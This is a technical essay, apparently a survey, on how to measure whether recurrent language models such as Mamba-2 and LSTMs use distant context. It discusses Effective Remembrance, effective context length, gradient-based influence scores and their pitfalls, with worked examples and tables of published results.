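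This reasoning needs only the perplexity curve. The curve shows that the recent tokens are less useful to the model than they could be, but not what has degraded the state, which could be the content of the opening, the length of the text, or something else. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025) reports that, on a variety of tasks, large recurrent models do better with a method that relies on a single chunk of the input than when they read everything. This also suggests that the rest of the text interferes, though the useful chunk need not be the most recent one.

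Effective Remembrance can demonstrate harm by itself when it is very high and the truncated context predicts the true next word well. If the total variation between two distributions is 0.95, they overlap by only 0.05, so no word can have a probability above 0.05 in both. If a truncated context within the training length gives the true next word a probability of 0.4, the full context must give it 0.05 or less, which raises the loss from 0.92 to at least 3.0. For the official Mamba-2 models, this would apply to truncation points after about 6,144, where the curves are already lower than at early truncation points.

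At lower values, the distance doesn't show whether the early tokens help. For example, with a three-word vocabulary, adding the early tokens could move model A's next-word probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and model B's from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Effective Remembrance is 0.2 for both. If the correct next word is the first of the three, the early tokens lower model A's loss by 0.34 nats (from 0.69 to 0.36) and raise model B's by the same amount.

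"Mishandled" could also mean that recent tokens no longer have much effect on the prediction. Strong influence from distant tokens doesn't imply this either, because tokens don't share a fixed total of influence. If a text opens with an instruction to reply in French and ends with a question, changing either one can change the next word.

### Hard cases

A model with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens has an Effective Remembrance of exactly zero for every truncation that leaves the window intact. The zero follows from the design, and it would be the same if the model made terrible use of the tokens inside the window. (In a stack of such layers the reach is longer, since each layer can pass information on from further back. In one model that Sun and colleagues tested, each layer saw 256 tokens, but the stack could in principle reach back about 5,000.)

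A model that ignores its context and always predicts words according to their overall frequency scores zero at every context length. It therefore perfectly meets the standard that distant tokens should have little effect. The problem is visible only at the end of the curve where the truncated context shrinks to a few words, because the value should rise there but stays at zero.

On passkey prompts, distant tokens should strongly influence the output. Suppose the key appears at position 1,000 of an 8,192-token prompt, and the model is about to produce the first digit. With the full context, a good model might give the correct digit a probability of 0.99. Without the key, it can only guess, giving each digit a probability of 0.1. The total variation between the two distributions is therefore 0.89 for every truncation that removes the key but keeps the question.

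An early token can even have a strong influence because it helps the model process later ones. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, trained a small RWKV-7, a recurrent model, on texts that name a key and then list random key-value pairs. At the end, the model has to give the value for one of the listed keys. With 1,024 pairs, it recalled the value 95% of the time when asked about the key named at the start, and 7.5% of the time when asked about another. The list is far too long to fit in the model's state, so the model uses the key named at the start to choose which pair to store. Removing that key would change the answer drastically, because the model used it to process everything that followed.

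Low values can also mislead. Suppose our inspection report mentions Halvorsen at position 12 and again at position 7,900. Removing the first mention may not change the output, even if the state preserved it perfectly, because the second mention is enough. Sun and colleagues saw this in a Transformer. Deleting distant copies of a word hurt predictions of that word only when it did not also occur in the last 2,000 tokens.

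Vakilian and colleagues use a measure similar to Effective Remembrance to detect when a text needs its distant context. They compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between the prediction from the full context and the one from the last 32 tokens. With a threshold of 0.6, the method detected 80–90% of the cases in which the true next word depended on more distant text, and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. In these Transformers, which were working within their normal range, a large distance usually meant that the early text was relevant. A large distance is harder to interpret in a failing model, because the prediction may change even when the early text is irrelevant.

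### The evidence from long-range tasks

State Passing lowered the Effective Remembrance curves. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use three tasks that require information from far back to answer the objection that it merely taught the models to forget. If it had, the models would behave like sliding-window models, with stable perplexity but no long memory.

| Task | Model and intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
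| BABILong: answering questions about facts scattered through a long text | 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, State Passing on the Pile | Better than the official model, with reasonable performance up to 256,000 tokens |
| Passkey retrieval | 370- and 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, fine-tuned with fitted noise | Works on texts at least twice as long as with ordinary fine-tuning; the larger model is perfect at 256,000 tokens |
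| Copying a string of 300 tokens after training on strings of 50 to 100 | 45-million-parameter Mamba-2, State Passing from the start of training | Character accuracy rises from 0.27 to 0.47 |

The passkey result is the most striking, but it doesn't come from the models whose curves improved. Those had State Passing, whereas the passkey models started from fitted noise. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu chose noise because a passkey text ends just after the key is given, and the state at that point may be a poor starting point for another text. The copying models are also different, since they are small and trained from scratch. BABILong is the closest match because it tests an official model after State Passing on ordinary text. Any later fine-tuning for the benchmark used sequences of 2,048 tokens and no State Passing, so the better results at long lengths must come from the earlier State Passing.

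The BABILong result is good evidence against the worry about forgetting, because a model restricted to its last 2,048 tokens could not use facts from further back. It is weaker evidence that the official models were overly influenced by the opening tokens. State Passing could improve the task by making the states on long texts more like those seen in training, whether or not the models had that fault. Effective Remembrance curves for the BABILong prompts would help. A model that uses distant text selectively should have high values when a necessary fact is far back and low values on most of the Pile.

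### Controls that would separate the explanations

At least three explanations of the early jump remain. The model may be fixated on whatever comes first. A long text may drive the state into an unfamiliar range, regardless of what the text contains. Or the model may have become oversensitive to all its input. They predict different results when we change different parts of a long text:

| Change to a text of 8,192 tokens | Fixation on the opening | Unfamiliar state only | Oversensitivity |
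|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first few hundred tokens | Large effect | Small effect | Large effect |
| Replace the opening with one of equal length from another document | Large effect | Small effect | Large effect |
| Change a few recent tokens and keep the opening | Small effect | Ordinary effect | Large effect |

The published jump suggests that an unfamiliar state is not the whole explanation, because a text that has lost a few hundred tokens is still almost 8,000 tokens long and should lead to much the same kind of state. The most useful new test would be to change recent tokens while keeping the opening, since this separates fixation from oversensitivity. Making the same change in a text shorter than the training length would show how large the effect normally is. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu do not report the test with changed recent tokens or the one with another document's opening. They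 also don't give curves for texts within the training length, which would show whether the jump appears only when the model is failing.

Researchers have measured how both kinds of change affect the loss of other models. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) studied the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on its loss, but replacing them with unrelated text did, so the loss depended on which distant words appeared but hardly on their order. Shuffling the last 20 tokens raised the loss far more. Sun and colleagues replaced up to 6,000 tokens of distant text with a passage from another book and found little change in their Transformer's overall perplexity. The effect grew as the replaced text came closer to the predicted word. Neither model showed any sign of relying too heavily on distant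 text.

Reporting the loss of both the full-context and truncated predictions would show whether the early tokens help. If a model's full-context predictions match the true probabilities, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from its full-context to its truncated predictions equals the average amount by which the early tokens reduce the loss. A large divergence with little or no reduction in loss would therefore prove that the full-context predictions are wrong. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu publish separate curves for perplexity and Effective Remembrance, which suggest this result for Mamba-2 but do not pair the two quantities on the same tokens.

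In a recurrent model, we can replace the state with one from another text and keep the recent tokens the same. Park and Yang took their model's first-layer state just after it had read a cue and put it into a run without one. This restored recall, but a state from a run with the wrong key did not. In a related experiment, an RWKV-7 trained to recall given pixels of handwritten digits could also fill in missing ones with 0.86 accuracy (chance is 0.5). Accuracy fell to 0.64 when the model received pixels from a different digit with the same amount of ink. Both experiments show that the content of the earlier input mattered, not just its presence.

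**Retraining.** All these changes may give a model input unlike anything in its training. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, point out that a model might be unable to use distant text and still do worse when somebody alters it. Their solution was to train a new model for each kind of altered context. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the extra context had disappeared:

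share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss without the extra context − loss with full context)

If the loss is 3.00 with the distant text intact, 3.01 with it altered and 3.04 without it, the alteration has removed a quarter of the benefit. With retrained Transformers, shuffling the sentences of the distant text removed only 14% of the benefit, and replacing the text with an earlier passage from the same document removed 69%.

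In the robotics study *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine retraining with changes to the state. Their system chooses a robot's next step from the last eight camera frames and a recurrent state that summarises everything before them. They tested it on 16 tasks that require memory. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, overall and on tasks that involve counting, such as repeating a movement a set number of times.

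| Condition | All tasks | Counting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | 57.3 | 67.0 |
| State cleared and rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| State not updated while the robot acts | 39.5 | 13.0 |
| State from another attempt at the same task | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| Separate model trained without the recurrent memory | 38.2 | 41.5 |

Clearing the state lowers performance by 30.5 percentage points. But a model that never had the memory does 11.4 points better than one that loses it, so more than a third of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar situation rather than the missing information. The other 19.1 points are a fairer estimate of what the memory contributes. On the counting tasks, replacing the state with one from a different attempt does much less damage than clearing it. The replacement may still roughly indicate how far the task has progressed, and it is at least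 the kind of state the model normally runs with.

For Mamba-2 at 8,192 tokens, the mismatch is reversed. The truncated context is short, like the sequences the model was trained on, while the full text is longer than those sequences. The matching control would be a model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and measured on the same texts. If its curve stayed low until near the end, the short training length would explain the early jump. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained models at several lengths, but they published no Effective Remembrance curves for that comparison.

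## Effective context length: how much context still lowers the loss

Effective Remembrance compares two predictions with each other, but not with the actual text. Effective context length is the number of recent tokens beyond which more context no longer lowers the loss by a stated threshold. Because the loss is computed from the true next token, this metric measures whether added context improves prediction.

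The idea goes back to the LSTM study by Khandelwal and colleagues. They took networks trained in the usual way, fed them only the last n tokens before each word, and compared the loss with that of the same networks given all the text since the start of the test text. They define the effective context size as the n at which perplexity comes within 1–2% of its value with unlimited context. A 1% difference in perplexity is a difference of about 0.01 in the average loss. At that threshold, the LSTM needed 150 tokens on newspaper articles and 250 on Wikipedia, which they summarise as about 200. Changing the network's size changed its perplexity but had little effect on how the loss fell with added context.

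The figure is an average, and the amount of context that helps varies widely by word. For determiners such as "the", the LSTM relied only on the last 10 tokens. Context beyond 50 tokens did not lower the loss on words that were frequent in the training text, but context beyond 200 tokens still lowered it on infrequent words.

The test is slow because, as with Effective Remembrance, every truncated prediction needs its own run. Scoring each of the Wikipedia set's 217,646 tokens with exactly 1,000 tokens of context takes about 218 million state updates, whereas an ordinary pass takes one per token.

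### Shuffling and replacing distant words

Truncation removes both the distant words and their order. To separate the two effects, Khandelwal and colleagues gave an LSTM 300 tokens of context and either shuffled or replaced the words beyond a chosen distance. Beyond 50 tokens, replacing the words raised the loss, but shuffling them hardly did. They concluded that the LSTM keeps only a rough impression of the topic from distant text.

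Further tests support this. For words that had appeared earlier in the text, but only more than 50 tokens back, removing just those earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, whereas removing all the distant text raised it by 12%. The LSTM was mostly inferring these words from their surroundings rather than copying them. For words that had occurred within the last 50 tokens, removing the occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, and removing the distant text raised it by about 3.5%. In our inspection report, such a model might retain from the opening that this is a survey with named staff, but not the name Halvorsen.

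The finding about word order may not apply to other models. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled 512 tokens of distant text given to Transformers and looked at predictions made 256 to 512 tokens after it. Shuffling removed 84% of the benefit of having that text, or 50% if each group of three adjacent words stayed together. The two studies disagree less than these percentages suggest, because the benefit was small. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered the Transformers' perplexity by only about 4%, which is a 0.04 nat reduction in loss. Losing 84% of that benefit raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, which could look like almost no effect in a test that reports the change in loss.

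### How the threshold changes the answer

The 1–2% threshold is a convention, and the result depends heavily on it. For example, suppose one invented model's loss with n tokens of context is 0.5 × e^(−n/50) above its loss with unlimited context, so the gap closes exponentially. For a second invented model, the gap is 2.5/n, which closes much more slowly.

| Allowed rise in perplexity | Effective context, exponential model | Effective context, slow model |
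|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 52 |
| 2% | 162 | 127 |
| 1% | 196 | 252 |
| 0.1% | 311 | 2,502 |

In the table, the two models rank in opposite orders at the two ends of Khandelwal and colleagues' range. Real models may often resemble the slow one. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. With a strict enough threshold, the effective context length of such a model is the longest context tested.

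A common variant compares each context length with the next longer one instead of with unlimited context, and stops when the gain drops below the threshold. Its result also depends on the step size. For the slow model and a threshold of 1%, steps of 100 tokens give an effective context length of 200, because going from 100 to 200 tokens lowers the loss by 0.0125 and going from 200 to 300 lowers it by only 0.004. Steps of 50 tokens give 100, because going from 100 to 150 lowers the loss by only 0.008. The original definition gives 252 for the same model and threshold.

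### Strong short-context models and the relative measure

A model that predicts well from a short context has less left to gain from a long one. Here are invented perplexities for two models:

| Context | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 30.0 | 22.0 |
| 200 tokens | 27.0 | 21.9 |
| 400 tokens | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| 800 tokens | 24.8 | 21.7 |

If context counts as effective only while each doubling lowers perplexity by at least 1%, the weaker model has an effective context length of 400 tokens and the stronger model has one of 100. But the stronger model does better with 100 tokens than the weaker one does with 800. It may extract information from the last 100 tokens that the weaker model gets only from 400.

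Changes in training can have a similar effect. Rathjens and colleagues found that Mamba models trained on few image patches did slightly better on short inputs than those trained on many. A model trained on long sequences therefore does slightly worse with short context, and part of its gain from extra context only makes up the difference.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, proposed a relative effective context length to make comparisons fairer. Transformer-XL is a Transformer that keeps its stored representations of one segment of text available while it reads the next. The new measure judges several models against a shared baseline. Let l_i(c, t) be the loss of model i on token t with a context of c tokens. The baseline is the best loss that any model in the group achieves on that token with the short context:

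b(c, t) = min over i of l_i(c, t)

Each model then gets a longer context c′, and its loss counts only where it beats the baseline:

f_i(c, c′) = average over t of min( b(c, t), l_i(c′, t) )

The relative gain is the resulting fall in perplexity, as a share of the baseline perplexity:

g_i(c, c′) = 1 − exp( f_i(c, c′) − f_i(c, c) )

No model's short-context loss is below the baseline, so f_i(c, c) equals the average baseline, which is the same for every model in the group. The procedure lengthens the context by a fixed step as long as the gain is at least 1%, then returns the last c. A parameter r restricts the average to the share r of tokens with the highest baseline loss.

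Dai and colleagues compared Transformer-XL with an LSTM and a QRNN, a recurrent network designed for speed, all with the same number of parameters:

| Model | Hardest 10% of tokens | Hardest 50% | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| QRNN | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| LSTM | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The LSTM's effective context length over all tokens matches the earlier estimate of about 200, but the match is partly luck because the definitions differ. Changing only which tokens are included in the measurement doubles the LSTM's value.

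The price of a shared baseline is that a model's score depends on the company it keeps. Suppose that model A has losses of 4.0 and 3.0 on two tokens with the short context, and of 3.4 and 3.0 with the long one. Adding other models to the group changes A's gain, though nothing about A has changed:

| Group | Short-context losses of the added model | Shared baseline | A's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
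| A alone | – | 4.0 and 3.0 | 26% |
| A and B | 3.5 and 2.0 | 3.5 and 2.0 | 5% |
| A, B and C | 3.3 and 2.5 | 3.3 and 2.0 | 0% |

Scores from different groups are therefore not comparable. Dai and colleagues tested a second group, in which a smaller Transformer-XL scored 700 on the hardest 10% of tokens. The drop from 900 could come from the smaller model, the different models it was compared with, or both.

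### When more context raises the loss

These definitions all assume that more context helps or at least does no harm. For many recurrent models, this assumption fails beyond the training length. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) found the familiar rise in perplexity in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and several sizes of Mamba-3. The Mamba-3 result conflicts with the more favourable report from that model's developers.

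Suppose a recurrent model has a perplexity of 20 with 40 tokens of context, 12 with 2,000, and 20 again with 8,192. Khandelwal and colleagues define effective context size as the shortest context that does about as well as the full one, which here is 40 tokens. That is far too low, since the model does much better with 2,000. Comparing each length with the best one instead of the full one avoids this problem. Plotting perplexity against context length is better still, because it shows both how far context helps and where it starts to hurt.

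The relative measure has the opposite fault, because it ignores harm. Suppose a longer context raises the loss by 1.0 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half. The average loss rises by 0.45. But if the model is alone in its group, the measure counts any loss above the baseline as equal to the baseline, and so records a gain of about 5%, which is over the 1% threshold. A model that had begun to fail could still show gains from tokens that improved by chance.

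We also can't reliably predict loss beyond the training length by extending the curve measured up to it. Kamber and Parhi studied a one-layer linear recurrent network with a state large enough to store its entire training context. They show that, under mild conditions on the data, all solutions with the lowest possible training loss respond identically to past inputs within the training length, but can differ arbitrarily beyond it. In their experiments, high learning rates led to solutions that did worse on long sequences. Real language models are far more complicated, but the result shows that a good curve up to a training length of 2,048 tokens doesn't guarantee good performance at 4,096.

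### Which tokens to score

Averaging the loss over every token in a segment takes little compute, but it mixes many context lengths. As *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) points out, a standard Transformer reading segments of N tokens has no context for the first token and N − 1 tokens for the last, so the average is about N/2. The same is true of a recurrent model that starts each segment from a zero state. So a loss reported for a context of 1,024 tokens may come from predictions that had about 512 tokens of context on average.

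Scoring tokens near the start of a segment, where there is little context, can make a model seem to benefit from distant text when it doesn't. Dai and colleagues tested Transformer-XL on a collection whose sentences had been shuffled to remove long-range information. Carrying representations over from the previous segment still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2. They attribute the gain to the tokens near the start of each segment, which otherwise lacked context. Scoring only tokens that have the full stated context removes this effect but requires more computation. O'Connor and Andreas compromised by scoring only tokens that were at least a certain distance into each segment.

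Even at a fixed context length, most tokens don't need distant text, and they dominate the average. Vakilian and colleagues measured the shortest sufficient context for each token, which gives a distribution of lengths with a long tail that an average would hide. This method also needs a threshold, and they required the true next token's probability to exceed the runner-up's by at least 0.2. They didn't test contexts shorter than 32 tokens, so the distribution doesn't cover those lengths.

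Another option is to calculate the loss only on tokens that need long context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that on short texts, models with lower perplexity also tend to do better at practical tasks, but several groups found that this relationship does not hold on long texts. LongPPL, which computes perplexity only over context-sensitive tokens, restores the relationship. Choosing those tokens is difficult, because if a reference model selects the ones it predicts better with more context, the test favours models that use distant text as the reference model does.

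Effective context length depends on the text as well as the model. Sun and colleagues found that distant context helped their Transformers more with novels than with textbooks or magazines. Effective context length can also understate how far back a model can use information. The model in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, which adds a recurrent state to attention, sometimes made accurate predictions from information more than 60,000 tokens back, but a few such successes would hardly change its average loss.

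### One stream, two targets

The kind of memory a model needs can depend on what it has to predict, even when the data is the same. Pal and Rojkova (2026), in *Context by Distinct Information*, trained small models on synthetic US Medicare claims, in which each patient's history is a sequence of diagnosis codes. One target was the next code, and the other was the cost of the next claim, sorted into ten classes of equal size.

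The comparison covers attention, a state-space model, and a cache that stores a token only if it differs enough from those already stored. The table gives the loss in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The next-code results are for sequences of 1,024 events.

| Model | Next code | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.396 | 3.276 |
| Cache | 8.483 | 3.276 |
| State-space model | – | 3.268 |
| State-space model with attention | 8.107 | – |
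| State-space model with cache | 8.085 | 3.268 |

Pal and Rojkova conclude that predicting the next code requires recalling particular earlier items, while predicting cost requires only a running summary. The cost results fit this conclusion, since adding the cache to the state-space model made no difference. But the differences between models are tiny, and every model did only about 0.05 bits better than guessing uniformly among the ten classes.

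The evidence on codes is harder to interpret. The state-space model with the cache beat plain attention by 0.311 bits, but adding a state-space model to attention had already gained 0.289. The cache on its own did slightly worse than attention. The plain state-space model's score on the long sequences would show how much the cache adds, but its score is reported only for short sequences, where it was 8.021, against 7.969 with the cache.

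Effective context length could be long whether a recurrent model keeps a specific distant event or only a total that includes it, so it does not distinguish the two. To predict a patient's total spending, the model could keep a single running sum, to which a claim from years ago contributes a little. To predict the return of a rare illness, it must have kept that one diagnosis.

### Removing context or retraining without it

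Cutting the context of a trained model measures how much that model relies on distant tokens. Training another model on short contexts instead measures how much models of that kind can gain from distant tokens. The two results can differ greatly. With only 13 tokens of context, Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM had a perplexity 25% higher than with unlimited context. They cite an LSTM by Chelba and others, trained with 13 tokens of context, whose perplexity was only about 8% higher than that of its unlimited counterpart (91 against 84). Training also differed in other ways between the two studies, so the difference between 25% and 8% can't be attributed to retraining alone.

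O'Connor and Andreas base their version of the retraining method on what they call usable information:

usable information = lowest loss without the extra context − lowest loss with it

Each term is the lowest expected loss any model of the chosen class can reach. Usable information therefore differs from the mutual information used in the theorem on short memory, which includes everything the past reveals in principle. Their example is a text that gives a user's password in hashed form (scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) and then continues with "The user's password is". The hash practically determines the password, but no efficient predictor can recover it, so the usable information is zero.

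Deleting whole classes of words from the distant text had very different effects depending on whether the model was retrained on what remained. With retraining, keeping only the nouns removed just 20% of the distant text's benefit for the next 256 tokens. For tokens further on, a model trained with only content words in the distant text did better than one trained with the full text. Similar deletions made only at test time raised the loss considerably, and much of that rise must come from the model's unfamiliarity with such text rather than from the missing information.

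Retraining has problems of its own. In theory, extra words can't reduce usable information, because a model could learn to ignore them. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the model with the full text did worse because it had more opportunity to overfit. Changing the context length can also affect how well training goes. In Pal and Rojkova's experiments, the attention model's loss on the next code rose from 7.991 bits with sequences of 256 events to 8.396 with 1,024. This doesn't show that the extra history was harmful, because the number of training steps was the same at every length. Pal and Rojkova compare only models trained at the same length.

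The same caution applies to *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), which trained Mamba and OPT, a Transformer, on small amounts of text at a range of sequence lengths. On a task that requires tracking entities through a passage, Mamba did best when trained on sequences of 128 to 1,024 tokens, while OPT benefited from sequences of up to 8,192. On a reading benchmark, Mamba's best length was 64 tokens. These results may mean that Mamba makes less use of distant text, or that it learns less well from long sequences.

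Removing distant context at test time is a fairer test of a recurrent model if its training included predicting tokens soon after a zero state. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their LSTM with truncated backpropagation through time, so it rarely had to do this. The official Mamba-2 models started every training sequence from a zero state, so their loss on a truncated context of up to 2,048 tokens is a reasonable estimate of what they can do with that much text. For models trained without such examples, O'Connor and Andreas trained one model while randomly cutting off part of the distant context, so that its training covered the missing text it would encounter at test time. This takes less compute than retraining at every context length.

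## Derivatives: how much a small change to an early token moves the output

Effective Remembrance and effective context length both remove whole stretches of text. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change to one token while everything else stays in place. Wang and colleagues define the influence score of position s on position t as

influence score = |∂y_t / ∂x_s|

The derivative score measures how much the output y_t changes per unit of change in the earlier input x_s. If the score is 0.81, raising x_s by 0.01 moves y_t by about 0.0081. The software that trains neural networks already computes such derivatives by working backwards from the output. Unlike truncation, this method covers all earlier positions in one backward pass for each output number.

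### The derivative of a recurrence

For one layer with its gates taken as given, only one term of the unrolled sum contains x_s, so the derivative is the coefficient of that term:

∂y_t/∂x_s = C_t (A_t A_(t−1) ··· A_(s+1)) B_s

In the scalar example with a decay of 0.9, an input two steps back has a score of 0.9² = 0.81, whatever the input's value. This score, the coefficient on the input, is also called an implicit attention weight.

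Researchers first encountered this product as an obstacle to training, because the gradient linking a later loss to an early token contains the same chain of factors. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), which builds on work by Bengio and others from 1994, explains that a product of matrices can shrink to zero or explode, just as a product of ordinary numbers can. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) describes how shrinkage causes the vanishing-gradient problem, in which long-term effects become exponentially smaller than short-term ones and the network can hardly learn them.

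In those older networks every unit could feed every other, so influence travelled along many paths. Le (2019), in *Memory and attention in deep learning*, counts n^(q−1) paths between two units q steps apart in a network of n units. When A_t is diagonal, each number in the state carries over only to itself at the next step, so it has a single path and the matrix product reduces to a separate ordinary product for each number.

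Mamba complicates this because a token also sets its own gate. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, give the exact derivative of the state:

∂h_t/∂x_s = (A_t ··· A_(s+1)) × [ ∂(B_s x_s)/∂x_s + (∂A_s/∂x_s) h_(s−1) ]

The bracket adds the token's effect on what it writes to its effect on how much of the older state survives.

If the gate g in the earlier update h_s = (1 − g) h_(s−1) + g x_s is the sigmoid of x_s, then at x_s = 0 the gate is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. When the old state is 6, the derivative with the gate held fixed is 0.5, but the full derivative is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0 − 6) = −1. Including the gate's change doubles the size of the derivative and flips its sign, because a larger input would erase more of the old state. When the old state is 2, the full derivative is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0 − 2) = 0, so the token's score is zero at every later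 position, even though the token halved the state from 2 to 1.

In *Sessa*, Horbatko (2026) calls the derivative with frozen gates a fixed-routing derivative and the full one an end-to-end derivative. The fixed-routing derivative isolates the memory mechanism, while the end-to-end derivative measures the actual effect of a small change on the model's output. Results for one don't carry over to the other.

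### The exponential-decay theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that in a single layer the end-to-end score falls at least exponentially with distance. Let A_max be the largest decay factor in any part of the state at any position. Then for every s < t,

|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C × A_max^(t−s)

where C does not depend on s or t. The theorem assumes that the inputs stay within a closed and bounded range, that the layer's parameters vary smoothly with the input, and that A_t is diagonal with entries strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues regard the conditions on range and smoothness as always satisfied. The condition on A_t holds for Mamba, gated linear attention and many related designs.

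The proof treats the two effects in the bracket separately. What the token writes passes through t − s later factors, each at most A_max, so it shrinks to at most A_max^(t−s) of its original size. The token's effect on older content takes a little more work, because a change in A_s rescales the contribution of every token before s. A contribution from position i has passed through t − i factors, and adding up A_max^(t−i) over all i < s gives at most

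A_max^(t−s) / (1/A_max − 1)

The remaining quantities are bounded by assumption, so constants can replace them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that state-space models forget distant tokens rapidly. The theorem alone does not imply this, because exponential decay can be very slow:

| A_max | A_max^8,192 | 1/(1/A_max − 1) | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 10⁻³⁶ | 99 | about 10⁻³⁴ |
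| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 999 | 0.28 |
| 0.9999 | 0.44 | 9,999 | about 4,400 |

If the largest factor is 0.9999, 44% of a contribution can survive 8,192 steps. The constant C also grows without limit as A_max approaches 1. At 0.9999, the last column doesn't fall below 1 until the token is about 92,000 positions back, so for most texts the theorem rules out almost nothing.

The bound can also be far too loose. Suppose that one of a thousand tokens has a decay factor of 0.9999 and the others have 0.9. A_max is then 0.9999, and A_max^1,000 is 0.90, but the actual product over the thousand tokens is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

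Huang and colleagues give a more informative expression. For a state number with base decay rate λ, Mamba's factors are exp(−λΔ_r), where Δ_r is the step size that token r produces. Their product is

exp( −λ × (sum of Δ_r from s + 1 to t) )

The decay therefore depends on the accumulated step size, not the number of tokens. If λΔ averages 0.001, the product after 8,192 tokens is 0.0003. If the steps shrink quickly enough, the sum stays finite and the product doesn't approach zero. With λΔ_r = 1/r², for example, the sum can't exceed 1.645, so at least 19% of a token's original contribution to the state remains at any distance. Huang and colleagues call this "freezing time". It is compatible with the theorem because A_max approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

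Horbatko states that an early token's influence in Mamba does decay exponentially if the average step size over every relevant interval stays above some positive constant. Whether a trained model meets that condition on real text has to be measured.

Small models can learn to keep an early token's influence from decaying. Huang and colleagues trained one-layer models to report the fifth token of a random 50-token sequence. Mamba was right every time when the input included each token's position, but only 8% of the time without it. In Mamba models that solved tasks of this kind, most decay factors were close to 0 before the target token and close to 1 from then on. S4D, a predecessor whose decay factors don't depend on the input, reached only 8% even with positions. Selective decay therefore gives Mamba an advantage only if something in the input marks the token to keep, and ordinary text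 often has no such mark.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the influence score against distance for Mamba models of several sizes. The plots are close to straight lines, as expected for exponential decay, both at initialisation and throughout training. Because untrained models also show this pattern, the researchers attribute it to the architecture and not only to the statistics of text. They add that Mamba's usual initialisation, which sets the entries of A to negative integers, speeds up the decay.

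A straight line on a log scale shows that the decay is exponential, but how far back a model's memory reaches depends on the slope, which is about a hundred times steeper for a decay factor of 0.99 than for 0.9999.

They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text scored higher than those in the middle. Mamba's high scores clustered near the end. The ratio of Mamba's scores to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially over the nearest 128 tokens. That range is too short to show what happens thousands of tokens back, where Mamba-2's Effective Remembrance is high.

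In a needle-retrieval test, Wang and colleagues hid a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and then asked about it. They used false statements so that a model couldn't answer from what it learned in training. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning.

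This is the expected direction if influence decays, but the two models differ in more than architecture, since Mamba-Codestral is a model for writing code. As with the passkey task, a wrong answer also doesn't show where the failure occurred. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also finds better recall for the end of a sequence than for the middle, but inserting random tokens before the question reduced recall of the most recent items the most. With fixed gates, extra tokens would shrink all the items in one part of a layer's state by the same proportion, so decay alone doesn't readily explain why the recent items lost their advantage. The paper concludes that recency is not an absolute feature of the architecture.

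**Corrupted images.** The most striking results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Wang and colleagues turned each image into a sequence of 1,024 pixels, followed by a token from which the model predicts the class. They trained three-layer models on clean images, then replaced some pixels with random noise at test time. The table gives the models' accuracy. Guessing would score 0.10.

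| Corrupted pixels | Mamba | RWKV | H3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.474 | 0.654 | 0.580 |
| Last 32 | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.569 | 0.535 |
| First 32 | 0.658 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.447 |
| 32 in the middle | 0.515 | 0.405 | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| Last 96 | 0.098 | 0.138 | 0.477 | 0.431 |
| First 96 | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.650 | 0.370 |

Noise in the last 32 pixels, a single row of the image, lowers Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, while noise in the first 32 barely affects it. The Transformer loses more accuracy from noise in the first pixels than in the last.

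Wang and colleagues see this as the recency bias that their theorem describes. It is good evidence that Mamba is extremely sensitive to the end of the sequence, but weaker evidence that it has lost information about the rest. Corrupting 32 pixels in the middle, about 500 positions back, lowers Mamba's accuracy by 16 percentage points, so those pixels still matter a good deal. The bottom row of a photograph seldom identifies its subject, and a model that ignored that row would probably do almost as well, so corrupting the row must do more harm than removing its information would.

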